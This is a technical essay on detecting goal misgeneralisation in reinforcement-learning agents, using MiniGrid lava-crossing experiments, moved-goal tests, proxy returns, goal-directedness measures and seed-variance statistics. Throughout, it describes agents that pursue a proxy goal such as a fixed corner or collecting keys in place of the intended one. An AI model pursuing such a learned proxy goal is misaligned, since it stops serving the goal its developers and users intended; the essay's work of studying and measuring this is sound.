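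The two experiments differ in several ways, and nobody has tested which difference matters. Jiang and colleagues gave the network a list of yes-or-no features for each cell, such as whether it contained lava. Weissenbacher and colleagues used a picture in which nine cells share 14 pixels, so cell boundaries fall inside pixels and a gap in the lava may be blurred. Their training also included easier levels, which left less practice on levels with two rivers. Their CNN failed more than a quarter of the two-river levels even with the goal in its usual place. If a tester's CNN scores well below 0.958 on such levels, it would be better to fix the training before moving the goal.

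Jiang and colleagues mainly wanted to test a network that doesn't use absolute position. It passes information between cells according to how they are related, for example whether one is next to another, to its left or in the same row. On three rivers this network scored 0.942, well above the CNN's 0.790. They suggest it may have done better because it uses only relative positions, whereas the CNN's fully connected layers have to learn about each place separately, and because it can pass information across the room in a single step.

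The researchers didn't move the goal to another corner or rotate the layout. A network that represents the goal as "to the right and below" might perform well with a moved goal, since the same relations apply anywhere in the room. Rotation would probably be harder, because the network treats left, right, up and down as different relations.

The researchers replaced the gaps in the lava with portals. On these levels, the CNN scored 0.040 and the relational network scored 0.096, even though they had given the relational network extra links to represent the portals. The relational network's advantage on levels with more lava hardly carried over to this new way of moving.

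### A transformer with rotation built in

The SiT replaces the ViT's positional embedding with weights that depend on the distance between pixels. Before comparing queries and keys, it adds a weighted contribution from every other pixel to each pixel's query, key and value. Pairs of pixels the same distance apart share the same weights. A 3 × 3 image has 81 ordered pairs, counting each pixel paired with itself, but only six different distances, so one set of weights has six numbers.

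Rotating a square image by 90 degrees doesn't change the distance between any two of its pixels. The SiT therefore does the same calculations in a different order, and the class token, which has no position in the image, doesn't change. The SiT chooses its move using only this token, so it gives each move the same probability in a rotated image as in the original.

Mirroring an image also preserves distances, but a mirrored level needs different moves, so the network has to distinguish it from the original. To do this, the SiT adds a step that finds a third pixel for each pair by turning right at the end of the line between them, then combines the attention scores along the three sides of the triangle. The weights in this combination depend on the angles and the order of the corners. Rotating the image keeps that order clockwise, but mirroring it reverses the order and changes the result.

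Some of the SiT's layers apply attention to 5 × 5 pixel neighbourhoods and others to the whole image. The local layers seem to matter for learning to cross lava, since a version without them scored only 0.03 on three rivers. The SiT takes two to five times as long to run as a ViT of similar size.

Building in a symmetry helps only if the task has it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, state the condition as

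$$R(s,a) = R(gs,ga), \qquad P(s' \mid s,a) = P(gs' \mid gs,ga),$$

where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $P$ is the probability that situation $s'$ follows. Both must stay the same when $g$ rotates everything. Reaching the green square meets the first condition, since it earns the same reward in every orientation. Reaching the bottom-right cell doesn't, because after a rotation the agent would have to go to a different corner of the layout.

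The SiT's design therefore prevents it from learning to go to the bottom-right corner in every orientation, even though the training reward would have allowed this proxy goal. But such a network can do badly where compass direction matters. Chang and colleagues show that when a task breaks the symmetry in only a few places, the errors can spread to the agent's estimates everywhere else, and they give a grid world in which a strictly equivariant agent can fail to learn. Their method applies the symmetry only where it appears to hold.

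### What the corner scores may mean

The SiT's return of 0.91 on rotated layouts follows almost directly from its design. The score lies between its returns on one and two rivers, as expected if the researchers rotated a mixture of both. The score also suggests that moves were relative to the agent's heading, since compass moves would have taken the agent the wrong way. The result is a useful check that the network works as intended, but it doesn't show which goal the network learned.

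The corner goals are more informative because the agent starts in the same place with the same lava whether the green square is in the bottom-right or the top-right corner. The SiT reached the top-right goal far more often than it could have by chance, so it must have responded to the position of the green square rather than just heading for one fixed corner. But with random goals it scored only 0.21 to 0.28, no better than an agent that ignores the green square.

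One explanation is that the SiT learned to go to whichever corner contains the green square, though this is an inference from the design that Weissenbacher and colleagues don't propose. If the agent starts in the top-left corner and the goal is in the top-right, rotating the level clockwise by 90 degrees puts the goal in the bottom-right, as in training, and the agent in the top-right. No training episode starts with the agent there, but agents pass through that corner when the gaps lead them along the top row or while they explore. The rotated lava also matches a possible level, since rotating a level with one river always gives another of the 42 possible levels. For the SiT, the test level is therefore like a training level that the agent is partway through. This doesn't apply to a goal in the middle of the room, because no rotation can move it to a corner.

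This explanation makes predictions about other versions of the SiT. All of them should do well on rotated layouts, since the design makes these equivalent to training. Their scores on corner goals could vary, because they depend on how well each version learned to act from unusual positions, and their scores on random goals should be low. Weissenbacher and colleagues' second table gives results for four versions:

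| Layers in the SiT | Rotated layout | Goal in another corner | Random goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One local, one global | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| One local, one global, with a different form of attention | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| One local, two global | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Two global | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The scores fit the predictions. Rotation makes little difference to any version, their scores differ with corner goals, and none does well with random goals. But the agent may also fail because it can't detect the goal. A green square in a corner has walls on two sides, and at this low resolution a square in the open may look too different for the network to recognise. This might be hard to distinguish from a preference for corners.

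A tester could learn more by moving the goal a short way out of the corner. In the 9 × 9 room, cells with odd row and column numbers never contain lava, so (7, 5), against the right-hand wall, and (5, 5), in the open, are always free. If the SiT reaches the corners but does no better at these cells than an agent that ignores the green square, it has learned something about corners. If it succeeds at (7, 5) and fails at (5, 5), it may need only a wall beside the goal.

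### Errors in the published tables

Weissenbacher and colleagues' paper gives each average with a ± value for the spread of the returns. Three of these values, 13.0, 18.0 and 42.0, can't be right as printed, because returns lie between 0 and 1. They are probably percentages, since 0.13, 0.18 and 0.42 would be plausible.

The two tables also list different scores for what appears to be the same network, the SiT with one local and two global layers. The scores are 0.91 on rotated layouts and 0.24 with random goals in one table, and 0.95 and 0.28 in the other. These differences are too small to affect the main comparison with the CNN, but they are a reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

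Every version of the SiT also has exactly the same average and spread for the top-right goal as for the bottom-left goal. The two tests are mirror images, which the SiT's design distinguishes, so small differences would be expected. Perhaps the researchers combined the results and entered them twice, so it is safer to treat the two rows as one result.

The main text describes the training method as "deep Q-learning (IMPALA)", but these are two different methods. Q-learning estimates the return from each action and picks the best, while IMPALA adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. According to the appendix, the experiment used an IMPALA program based on TorchBeast, the same software Jiang and colleagues used, so anyone repeating the experiment should start from that.

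### Newer agents and language models

In newer grid-world studies, Brown and Young tested which objects CNN agents preferred, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ways of choosing training levels. Brown and Young trained their agents for 3 million steps per stage in 8 × 8 mazes, using 128 × 128 pixel images. Neither study reports scores for a CNN and a transformer on moved goals and rotated lava crossings, so the 2024 results remain the closest comparison for a new run.

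Language models have also been tried in rotated grids. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the agent in MiniGrid. They described the whole grid to it in text and asked it to reach the goal square one move at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open rooms to mazes. On average, 97% of the model's moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest.

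The researchers then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest path. They found no statistically significant difference in any of their measures. This suggests that the model didn't rely much on the grid's orientation, though it doesn't prove that the changes had no effect.

This result can't be compared with the CNN's 0.00 on rotated layouts. The CNN learned its goal from rewards on levels where the green square was always in the same corner. The researchers described the task to the language model in its prompt and did not train it on grids with a fixed goal. It could not have learned from such grids to treat a particular corner as the goal, so rotating the layouts could not reveal that mistake.

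Two other tests by Arghal and colleagues come closer to goal misgeneralisation. When a grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key resembles a proxy goal that the model acquired before the experiment, though a weak one, since the model still reached the goal 99% of the time in the first test.

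Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. These networks identified about 70% of cells correctly and on average placed the goal within two cells of its true position. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. They take this as evidence that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of direction towards the goal. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since there are only four moves and often more than one is optimal.

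To test fixed-goal training in a language model, researchers would have to train it on many grids with the goal always in one corner, and then move the goal. They would also need to compare the trained model with the original, because GPT-OSS-20B could already find goals in different places when asked.

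## Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

The convolutional network had an average return of 0.08 when the green square was in a new corner. It may have gone to the old corner or lost its skill, and a tester has to record what the agent did in each episode to find out which.

An invented example shows how much the average can hide. Suppose two agents each play 200 episodes on levels with one river and the green square in the top-right corner, and each reaches the square 16 times. If a success earns about 0.96, both have an average return of 0.08. But their episodes end very differently:

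| How the episode ended | Corner agent | Lava agent |
|---|---|---|
| On the green square | 16 | 16 |
| Timeout in the old corner | 150 | 10 |
| Death in lava | 20 | 120 |
| Timeout anywhere else | 14 | 54 |
| Average return | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The river always lies between the start and the old corner, so the corner agent crossed lava safely at least 150 times. It kept its skill but went to the wrong place, as we would expect from goal misgeneralisation. The lava agent mostly failed to cross at all. This is a capability failure, and we can infer little from it about where the agent was heading.

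### Recording how each episode ends

MiniGrid makes most of this easy to record. At every step it returns the reward and two flags, one for whether the episode has ended and one for whether it has run out of time. If the episode ended with a positive reward, the agent reached the green square, and if it ended with no reward, the agent died in lava. For timeouts, the tester also needs the agent's position, which the program can read from the environment.

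An agent that reaches the old corner usually times out there, because entering the empty cell no longer ends the episode. In training it never had to choose a move from that corner, so its next move is somewhat arbitrary. If an agent without memory always takes its most probable move, and that move is into a wall, the image stays the same and the agent repeats the move until the episode times out.

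An agent that samples its moves from the network's probabilities may reach the old corner and then drift away. In the 9 × 9 room it has about 300 steps left after arriving, enough to wander into lava or onto the green square. The final position would then be misleading, so it is safer to also record when the agent first enters the old corner. An episode in which it got there before dying or succeeding is evidence for the proxy goal.

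First arrivals also reveal an agent that checks the old corner before going to the green square. On a level with one vertical river, this detour to a top-right goal takes 18 moves and still earns a return of 0.95 if the agent doesn't have to turn, so it would be easy to miss from the return alone.

The proxy return summarises these arrivals in one number, the return that the same behaviour would earn if the proxy goal were the one rewarded. If the timeouts in the table were the agents' only visits to the old corner, and each arrival would have earned 0.96, the corner agent's proxy return is 0.72 and the lava agent's is 0.05.

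Abdel Sadek and colleagues used proxy returns in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In training, the mouse got a reward only for reaching the cheese. For the proxy return, the researchers gave it a point during evaluation the first time it entered the corner. Agents that did badly once the cheese moved still had high returns on levels with the cheese in the corner. This shows that they had learned to navigate mazes, but not that they kept the skill when the cheese moved. Their proxy returns were also high on the levels with moved cheese, so they could still navigate those mazes.

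Some proxy goals are harder to score. In another of their mazes, with ten keys and three chests, the mouse earned a reward only for opening chests. The researchers measured the average number of keys it was carrying. An average above three suggests that it was collecting keys for their own sake, since there were only three chests.

The length of the agent's route helps show whether it reached the old corner by skill or by luck. The tester can use a search to find the shortest route from the start to that corner, then divide the number of steps the agent took by the length of that route. A ratio close to 1 means the agent walked there directly, while an agent that wandered in by chance will usually have a much higher ratio. If turning takes the agent a step, the search should count turns as well.

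Total episode length is a worse measure here, although it can work well elsewhere. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) used it to measure skill in small mazes with two objects, where reaching either object ended the episode. A trained agent took 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random one. In the lava crossing, however, the corner agent stays until the time limit, while the lava agent dies early. If deaths and successes take about 10 steps, the corner agent's episodes last 267 steps on average and the lava agent's 110, so the more skilful agent looks worse.

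Even in the mazes, the mean number of steps could be misleading. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention agents that solved more than half of the levels perfectly and got stuck in the rest, which could give a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4. They rarely saw this. Counting the stuck episodes separately avoids the problem.

### Allowing for accidental success

In the example's 16 successes, the agent may have reached the goal by accident on its way to the old corner. To judge this, the tester needs a baseline from an agent that ignores the goal.

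Langosco and colleagues estimated this for CoinRun by calculating how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed a randomly placed coin less often than this baseline predicts. The coin therefore seems to have influenced them somewhat, even though the researchers describe the agent as generally ignoring it.

They also counted how often the agent died or got stuck, but only on the training levels. This is reasonable if moving the coin doesn't make a level harder. In the lava crossing, deaths on the changed levels matter most, because a moved goal or a rotated layout might cause them.

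Ramanauskas and Şimşek placed an invisible object in their mazes and found that an agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on it about 20% of the time. They therefore treated reaching one object first in 80% of episodes as a full preference for it. The same reasoning applies to random goals in the lava crossing. On levels with one river, an agent that always heads for the old corner steps on a randomly placed goal on the way 29% of the time, so it would reach the corner first in 71% of episodes. A tester who expected 100% would underestimate how strongly the agent preferred the corner.

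The tester could hide the goal in a lava grid by removing the green square from the image, but the agent has never seen a level without one and might behave strangely for that reason. A better method is to run the agent on ordinary levels, with the green square in its usual corner, and count how often it crosses the top-right cell on the way there. If the corner agent does this in 15 of 200 episodes, its 16 successes with the moved goal are not evidence that it was looking for the green square.

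This count covers only the walk to the old corner, since an ordinary episode ends there. It should be compared with test successes that came before the agent first reached the old corner, because later ones could be the result of wandering.

A random agent is another baseline when the proxy is collecting an object. In the grid world with apples, monsters and shields, Shah and colleagues found that agents trained on longer episodes still picked up some shields after the monsters were gone, at about the same rate as a random agent. These pickups were therefore not evidence that the agents were pursuing shields. The agent trained on short episodes collected more shields.

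### Mapping success by goal position

Testing with the goal in only one new corner may not distinguish an agent that seeks corners from one that seeks the green square but can't reach it. Placing the goal in every free cell in turn gives much more evidence for telling them apart.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in their cheese maze, using 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese. They ran each trained agent for 512 steps on every level, then coloured each cell by the agent's average return with the cheese there. Distance has little effect on these returns, because the discount is only 0.1% per step. Cheese 24 steps away still allows a return of 0.977, so a dark cell means that either walls cut the cheese off completely or the mouse usually failed to reach it.

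The maps show that some agents succeeded at few positions and others almost everywhere, depending on how the researchers had trained them. Some otherwise successful agents had "blind spots", positions where they failed for no obvious reason. Each map comes from one maze and the first of eight training seeds, so we can't tell from the maps how common such blind spots are.

The lava-crossing level with a vertical river in column 4 and a gap at (4, 4) has 42 possible goal positions. A corner-seeker that ignores the green square always walks the same route to the old corner. It succeeds only if the goal is on that route, so its map would have 12 bright cells in a line from the start to the corner and 30 dark ones.

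An agent might head for the green square but never have learned to move up or left. It can reach all 20 goal positions on its own side of the river, the gap, and the 12 positions on the far side that are level with the gap or below it. Its map therefore has 33 bright cells, and it fails only in the block of 9 cells at the top right. However, this agent and the corner-seeker could both fail on this level in a test that used only the top-right corner.

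A third agent might lose its skill whenever the image looks too different from training. It would succeed when the goal is close to the old corner and fail when it is far away. Its map could resemble a corner-seeker's, especially if the corner-seeker takes different routes that spread the line on its map into a patch. The two can be told apart with a second map, which shows how often the agent reached the old corner first for each goal position. The corner-seeker gets there even when the green square is on the other side of the room, while the agent that has lost its skill often reaches neither the corner nor the square.

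A full set of maps is practical in a room this small. With one river, there are 42 levels with 42 goal positions each, or 1,764 combinations. If the agent always takes its most probable move, one episode per combination is enough.

If the map has a dark block like the one at the top right, the tester can check whether the agent lacks the skill to get there. The tester could train the agent briefly on levels with the goal in the dark block, as in the tuning condition of Shah and colleagues, and give a new network the same amount of training. If the old agent soon succeeds and the new one doesn't, the old agent already had most of the skill. But the old agent will have learned to cross lava in its original training, so this result is only weak evidence about whether it lacked a specific move. The tester can check that more directly by moving the start so that the agent has to go up to reach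 its usual goal.

### The agents-and-devices test

A statistical test can replace the tester's judgement about whether a route looks purposeful. Langosco and colleagues adapted one from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues. It compares whether a trajectory (the sequence of positions and moves in an episode) is better explained by an agent pursuing some goal or by a device following a fixed rule without one.

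Write $\tau$ for the trajectory, $R$ for a possible goal and $d$ for a possible device. The test calculates

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The first sum is the probability of the trajectory if an agent produced it, averaged over the goals it might have had. The second is the probability if a device produced it, averaged over the rules it might have followed. The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of the goals and rules. Langosco and colleagues count a policy as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is on average greater than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The same calculation shows which goal fits best, because the probability of $R$ given the trajectory is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

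The researchers tried this in a 20 × 20 grid. Every accessible square was equally likely to be the goal. They assumed that an agent takes a best move most of the time and a random one otherwise, and averaged over all possible error rates. A device chose its move based only on the kind of cell in front of it, such as a wall or an empty cell, and could also make random errors.

They then scored four kinds of trajectory. The numbers are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so the lower one is the better explanation.

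| Trajectory | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row represents goal misgeneralisation. The difference between 14.1 and 30, in natural logarithms, makes the trajectories about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation. The third row represents a capability failure, and the device explanation fits it slightly better. The test doesn't distinguish the misgeneralising policy from the successful one, because both go straight to a goal and differ only in reward.

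These trajectories came from a script, not a trained network. The script drew the shortest paths, and for the capability failure it took 50 random steps unless it came across the memorised route. The results show that the method can separate clear cases. A trained network's behaviour may be less clear, for example if it crosses the first river neatly and then gets stuck at the second.

Langosco and colleagues say that it is generally hard to choose sensible prior weights for the possible goals, and that the calculation soon becomes impossible in large environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive. The lava grid has only 49 cells, so its size is not a problem, but the result still depends on which devices the tester includes. For example, the rule "go right if the way is free, otherwise go down" leads to the bottom-right corner of an empty room without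 ever referring to the corner. If the devices include rules like this, they may explain a walk to the corner quite well.

### Scoring one goal at a time

A tester who already suspects a proxy goal can use a simpler measure. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how much better a named goal predicts an agent's moves than random choice does. In a grid world, their measure is

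$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here $U$ is the goal, $a_t$ is the move the agent makes in situation $s_t$, and $|A|$ is the number of moves available. The model $\pi_\beta$ is more likely to choose moves that serve the goal, and $\beta$ sets how reliably it does so. The measure uses the best-fitting $\beta$, so an agent can score well without being perfect.

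In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model predicts its choices with an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

In a lava test, the tester could use the same recorded episodes to calculate one score for "reach the green square" and another for "reach the old corner". The scores will differ only where the two goals require different moves. In the level with a gap at (4, 4), the routes to both corners are the same up to the gap. After that, the agent should go right and up to reach the green square, or right and down to reach the old corner. An agent that dies before the gap provides no evidence for either goal over the other, and a tester who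 includes its moves may give both goals a good score.

The measure could also mislead a tester, because an agent that reliably avoids a goal scores as highly as one that reliably reaches it. The goal predicts both agents' moves equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than random.

### Does any behaviour fit some goal?

All these methods are open to the objection that a tester who chooses the goal after seeing the behaviour can find one to fit any behaviour. An agent that walks straight into lava can be described as competently pursuing the goal of reaching lava, and one that pushes against a wall as competently staying where it is. If these count as goals, no behaviour can be classed as a capability failure.

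The training reward rules out many of these goals. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define goal misgeneralisation as requiring that the agent was capable at the intended goal in training. An agent that wanted to reach lava would have earned no reward in training, so it fails this condition. A goal of reaching lava doesn't explain why an agent crossed safely in training and walks into lava only after the green square has moved.

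The definition is too strict to apply literally, because "capable" means following an optimal policy in every situation it covers, which no trained network is likely to do. Shah and colleagues ask for a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task. This is easier to test, but the tester must decide what is trivial. Reaching the old corner across a river seems non-trivial, unlike standing still.

The most useful precaution is to name the proxy goal before running the test. The tester can write down a prediction that the agent will reach the bottom-right cell first, by a nearly shortest route, in most levels where such a route exists. This prediction could easily fail. If the agent keeps ending up in the bottom-left corner instead, the tester can propose a new goal, but needs to check it on new levels.

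The tester should also name some rival goals. Going to the old corner, moving down and to the right, and looking for a corner without lava would all have earned a high reward in training. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain their agents' behaviour, and in CoinRun they compared moving right with moving to the end wall. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which fits the goal of moving right. But they say a plausible proxy is enough for their purpose. This seems fair, since it can be clear that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal before anyone knows exactly which goal it is.

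Simplicity can help choose between the remaining goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes sampling simple reward functions, such as ones that give a reward in only a few situations, and checking whether a policy is close to optimal for many of them. A goal that needs a separate instruction for every cell would then count for little. The agents-and-devices test has a similar but weaker safeguard. It spreads its prior weight over every possible goal, so the goal that best fits the data starts with only a small share.

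None of this shows what the network represents internally. It may be acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid, like the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested. A network that has only seen the green square in one corner might, in effect, still represent the square as being there after it has moved. It would then walk to the old corner exactly as an agent seeking the corner would, and no one could tell the two apart from a record of their positions. Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour and don't require the network to represent one. The difference may not matter to a tester who wants to predict where the agent will go, but it would matter to someone trying to repair the network.

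### How low is a low reward?

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* criticises Langosco and colleagues for never defining a low reward. The same criticism applies to Friedl and colleagues, who say "very suboptimal" without giving a number. An agent that reaches the moved goal in half of its episodes could count as a success or a failure, depending on the threshold the tester chooses.

The same paper surveys the reference values researchers have used, including the best and worst possible returns and the returns from doing nothing or acting at random. Several of these are little help in MiniGrid. Doing nothing and dying both earn 0, the worst possible return, so no agent can score lower than one that stands still. A random agent will often die in lava, so beating it takes little skill.

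Two other values are more useful for judging the agent's return. The upper value is the return the same agent earns on unseen levels with the goal in its usual place and the same number of crossings. The lower value is the return it would earn by accident if it ignored the green square. A return near the lower value is clearly low, because the agent did no better than if the goal had been invisible.

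The tester can also fix a threshold in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a distinguishing level as one where some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than a chosen constant $C$ short of the best possible return. On a single level of the lava crossing, any $C$ from just above 0 to 0.9 gives the same result for a corner-seeker that misses the green square.

The choice matters more for averages over many episodes. One version of the rotation-symmetric transformer averaged 0.71 when the green square was in a new corner, so it must have failed in about a quarter of its episodes. If most of those ended in the old corner, the agent was sometimes pursuing the proxy goal, and if most ended in lava, it was sometimes failing to cross.

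## Reading the spread across episodes and across seeds

Recording how each episode ends shows what one agent does after the goal moves. A second agent, trained by the same program with a different seed, may behave differently even if both do equally well on the training levels. A tester who wants to judge the training method therefore needs agents trained with several seeds, and has to know whether a published ± value describes variation across episodes or across seeds.

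### Three kinds of spread

A single agent's returns vary from episode to episode, because it succeeds on some levels and fails on others. If it plays $m$ episodes with returns $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and their average is $\bar{x}$, the standard deviation across episodes is

$$s_{\text{episode}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_j-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Agents trained with different seeds also differ in their average returns. If $n$ agents have averages $\bar{x}_1,\dots,\bar{x}_n$ and the mean of these is $M$, the standard deviation across seeds is

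$$s_{\text{seed}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\bar{x}_i-M)^2}.$$

The mean $M$ is itself uncertain, since a new set of agents would give a slightly different one. Its standard error is $s_{\text{seed}}/\sqrt{n}$, and *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives the usual approximate 95% confidence interval:

$$M \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_{\text{seed}}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Training more agents narrows this interval but doesn't make the agents more alike. With few seeds, the multiplier 1.96 is too small, because a handful of agents gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The t distribution corrects for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.26 for ten seeds, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three.

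Researchers print all three quantities as a ± value or a shaded band. Abdel Sadek and colleagues shade one standard error around the mean over their seeds. With eight seeds, the standard deviation across agents would be 2.8 times as large as that standard error. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises against reporting standard errors. It recommends confidence intervals for readers interested in average performance, and standard deviations or tolerance intervals (ranges that should contain a stated share of all agents) for those interested in individual agents. A moved-goal test is mostly about individual agents, since an average can hide that some of them go to the old corner.

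### The ± values in the lava-crossing table

Weissenbacher and colleagues report that the convolutional network's return was 0.08 ± 0.27 with the goal in the top-right corner and 0.69 ± 0.43 on levels with two rivers. They call the ± values error bars but don't say what these measure. We can work this out from how MiniGrid assigns reward.

Suppose a success always earns $r$, a failure earns 0, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. The mean return is $\mu = pr$, and the standard deviation across episodes is

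$$r\sqrt{p(1-p)} = \sqrt{\mu(r-\mu)}.$$

With $r = 0.96$, a mean of 0.08 gives √(0.08 × 0.88) ≈ 0.27, and a mean of 0.69 gives √(0.69 × 0.27) ≈ 0.43. Both match the printed values. The formula also comes within 0.02 of the other values for the CNN, the ViT and the two SiTs if 13.0 and 42.0, which are impossible as printed, are percentages.

The table therefore almost certainly shows the spread across episodes, although this is an inference. The values could be standard deviations across seeds only if nearly every agent either always succeeded or always failed. A mean of 0.08 would then imply that about one agent in 12 always succeeded, which would require about a dozen seeds.

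They report using four seeds for Procgen and three for Atari but don't give the number of seeds for the lava crossing. The 200 test episodes may come from one agent or from several, and the standard deviation over all the episodes would be about the same either way. So the ± values give almost no information about whether a convolutional network trained with another seed would also score 0.08.

Standard deviations across episodes can also make a clear difference look doubtful. With the goal in the top-right corner, the larger SiT scored 0.71 ± 0.44 and the CNN scored 0.08 ± 0.27, so their ranges overlap. But if each result comes from 200 episodes of one agent, the standard errors are only 0.44/√200 ≈ 0.03 and 0.27/√200 ≈ 0.02. The gap of 0.63 is then about 17 times its own standard error, which is strong evidence that these two agents differ. Showing that the two designs differ would require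 training agents with more seeds.

### One average from two different groups of agents

The CNN's average of 0.69 on two rivers could describe very different groups of agents. Here are two invented groups of ten, in which each agent plays 200 episodes and each success earns 0.96:

| | Uniform group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per agent | 144 for all ten | 198 for seven agents, 18 for three |
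| Mean return | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Standard deviation over all 2,000 episodes | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Standard deviation across agents | 0.00 | 0.42 |

In the uniform group, every agent succeeds 72% of the time, although real agents with the same ability would differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. In the mixed group, seven agents are nearly perfect and three nearly always fail. A table that gives only the mean and the spread over episodes would have the same entries for both groups.

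The two groups need different remedies. If every agent fails on more than a quarter of the levels, the network or the training needs to improve. If three agents in ten fail almost completely, the developer could train several agents and keep a good one, because the bad ones would be obvious from their scores on the training levels.

Suppose the average return with a moved goal is 0.48. Every agent might reach the green square about half the time, or about half of the agents might always reach it while the others always go to the old corner. In the second case, a developer who trains a single agent has about an even chance of getting one that ignores the green square. The developer could not tell this from the agent's return in training, and would have to test each new agent on levels where the goal has moved.

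### Why more episodes do not replace more agents

If a tester trains $n$ agents and runs each for $m$ episodes, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(M) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the true standard deviation across agents and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ is the typical one across the episodes of a single agent. More episodes per agent reduce only the last term.

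Suppose training produces a nearly perfect agent 70% of the time and a failing one 30% of the time, with the same success rates as in the mixed group. One agent's average return over 200 episodes then has a standard deviation of about 0.40 around the true mean of 0.69. The standard deviation would still be about 0.40 if that agent ran for 20,000 episodes. If the tester instead split the same 200 episodes across 20 separately trained agents, ten episodes each, it would fall to 0.09.

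*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured these sources of variation in a grid world similar to MiniGrid, where the agent had to pick up a red ball within 32 steps while seeing only the cells in front of it. Reveron-Fonseca trained a network with memory and one without on the same 30 seeds. Each trained agent then played the same 64 test maps three more times with fresh random choices of action, to measure how much its score varied with its weights fixed. This evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variation between seeds for the network with memory and 37% for the network without, and the rest came from differences between the agents.

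The choice of test maps also adds uncertainty. In the same experiment, estimating the gap between the two networks to within 5 percentage points would take 21 seeds for those 64 maps alone, but 178 seeds for new maps. No number of seeds would be enough to estimate the memory-free network's own score on new maps that precisely. Reveron-Fonseca recommends testing on more maps in such cases.

The lava crossing largely avoids this problem, because a tester can run all 42 levels with one river, or even all 1,576 with three. For an agent that always takes its most probable move, one episode on each of the 42 levels gives its exact average. Drawing 200 episodes at random would mostly repeat levels and give a less accurate estimate.

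*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed for measurements such as text generation speed, where data from within one run can show that the variation between seeds must be small. It rejects a single seed for the claim that a method is stable across runs, because that claim is about the seeds themselves. The claim that a training method produces agents that seek the green square is also about what happens across seeds, so it needs more than one.

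### The same training, different goals

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training setting. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. The standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was 0.001 on ordinary test images and 0.024 on pixelated ones.

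Lava-crossing training with a fixed goal is underspecified, so similar scores on ordinary levels are no evidence that agents will behave alike once the goal moves.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes to measure how much an agent's apparent goal depends on its seed. They started from the maze of Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line then preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

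In that maze, the program shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so the agent often had no red line to choose. The preference for the gem had appeared with several seeds, but every run shared this flaw, so more seeds would not have exposed it.

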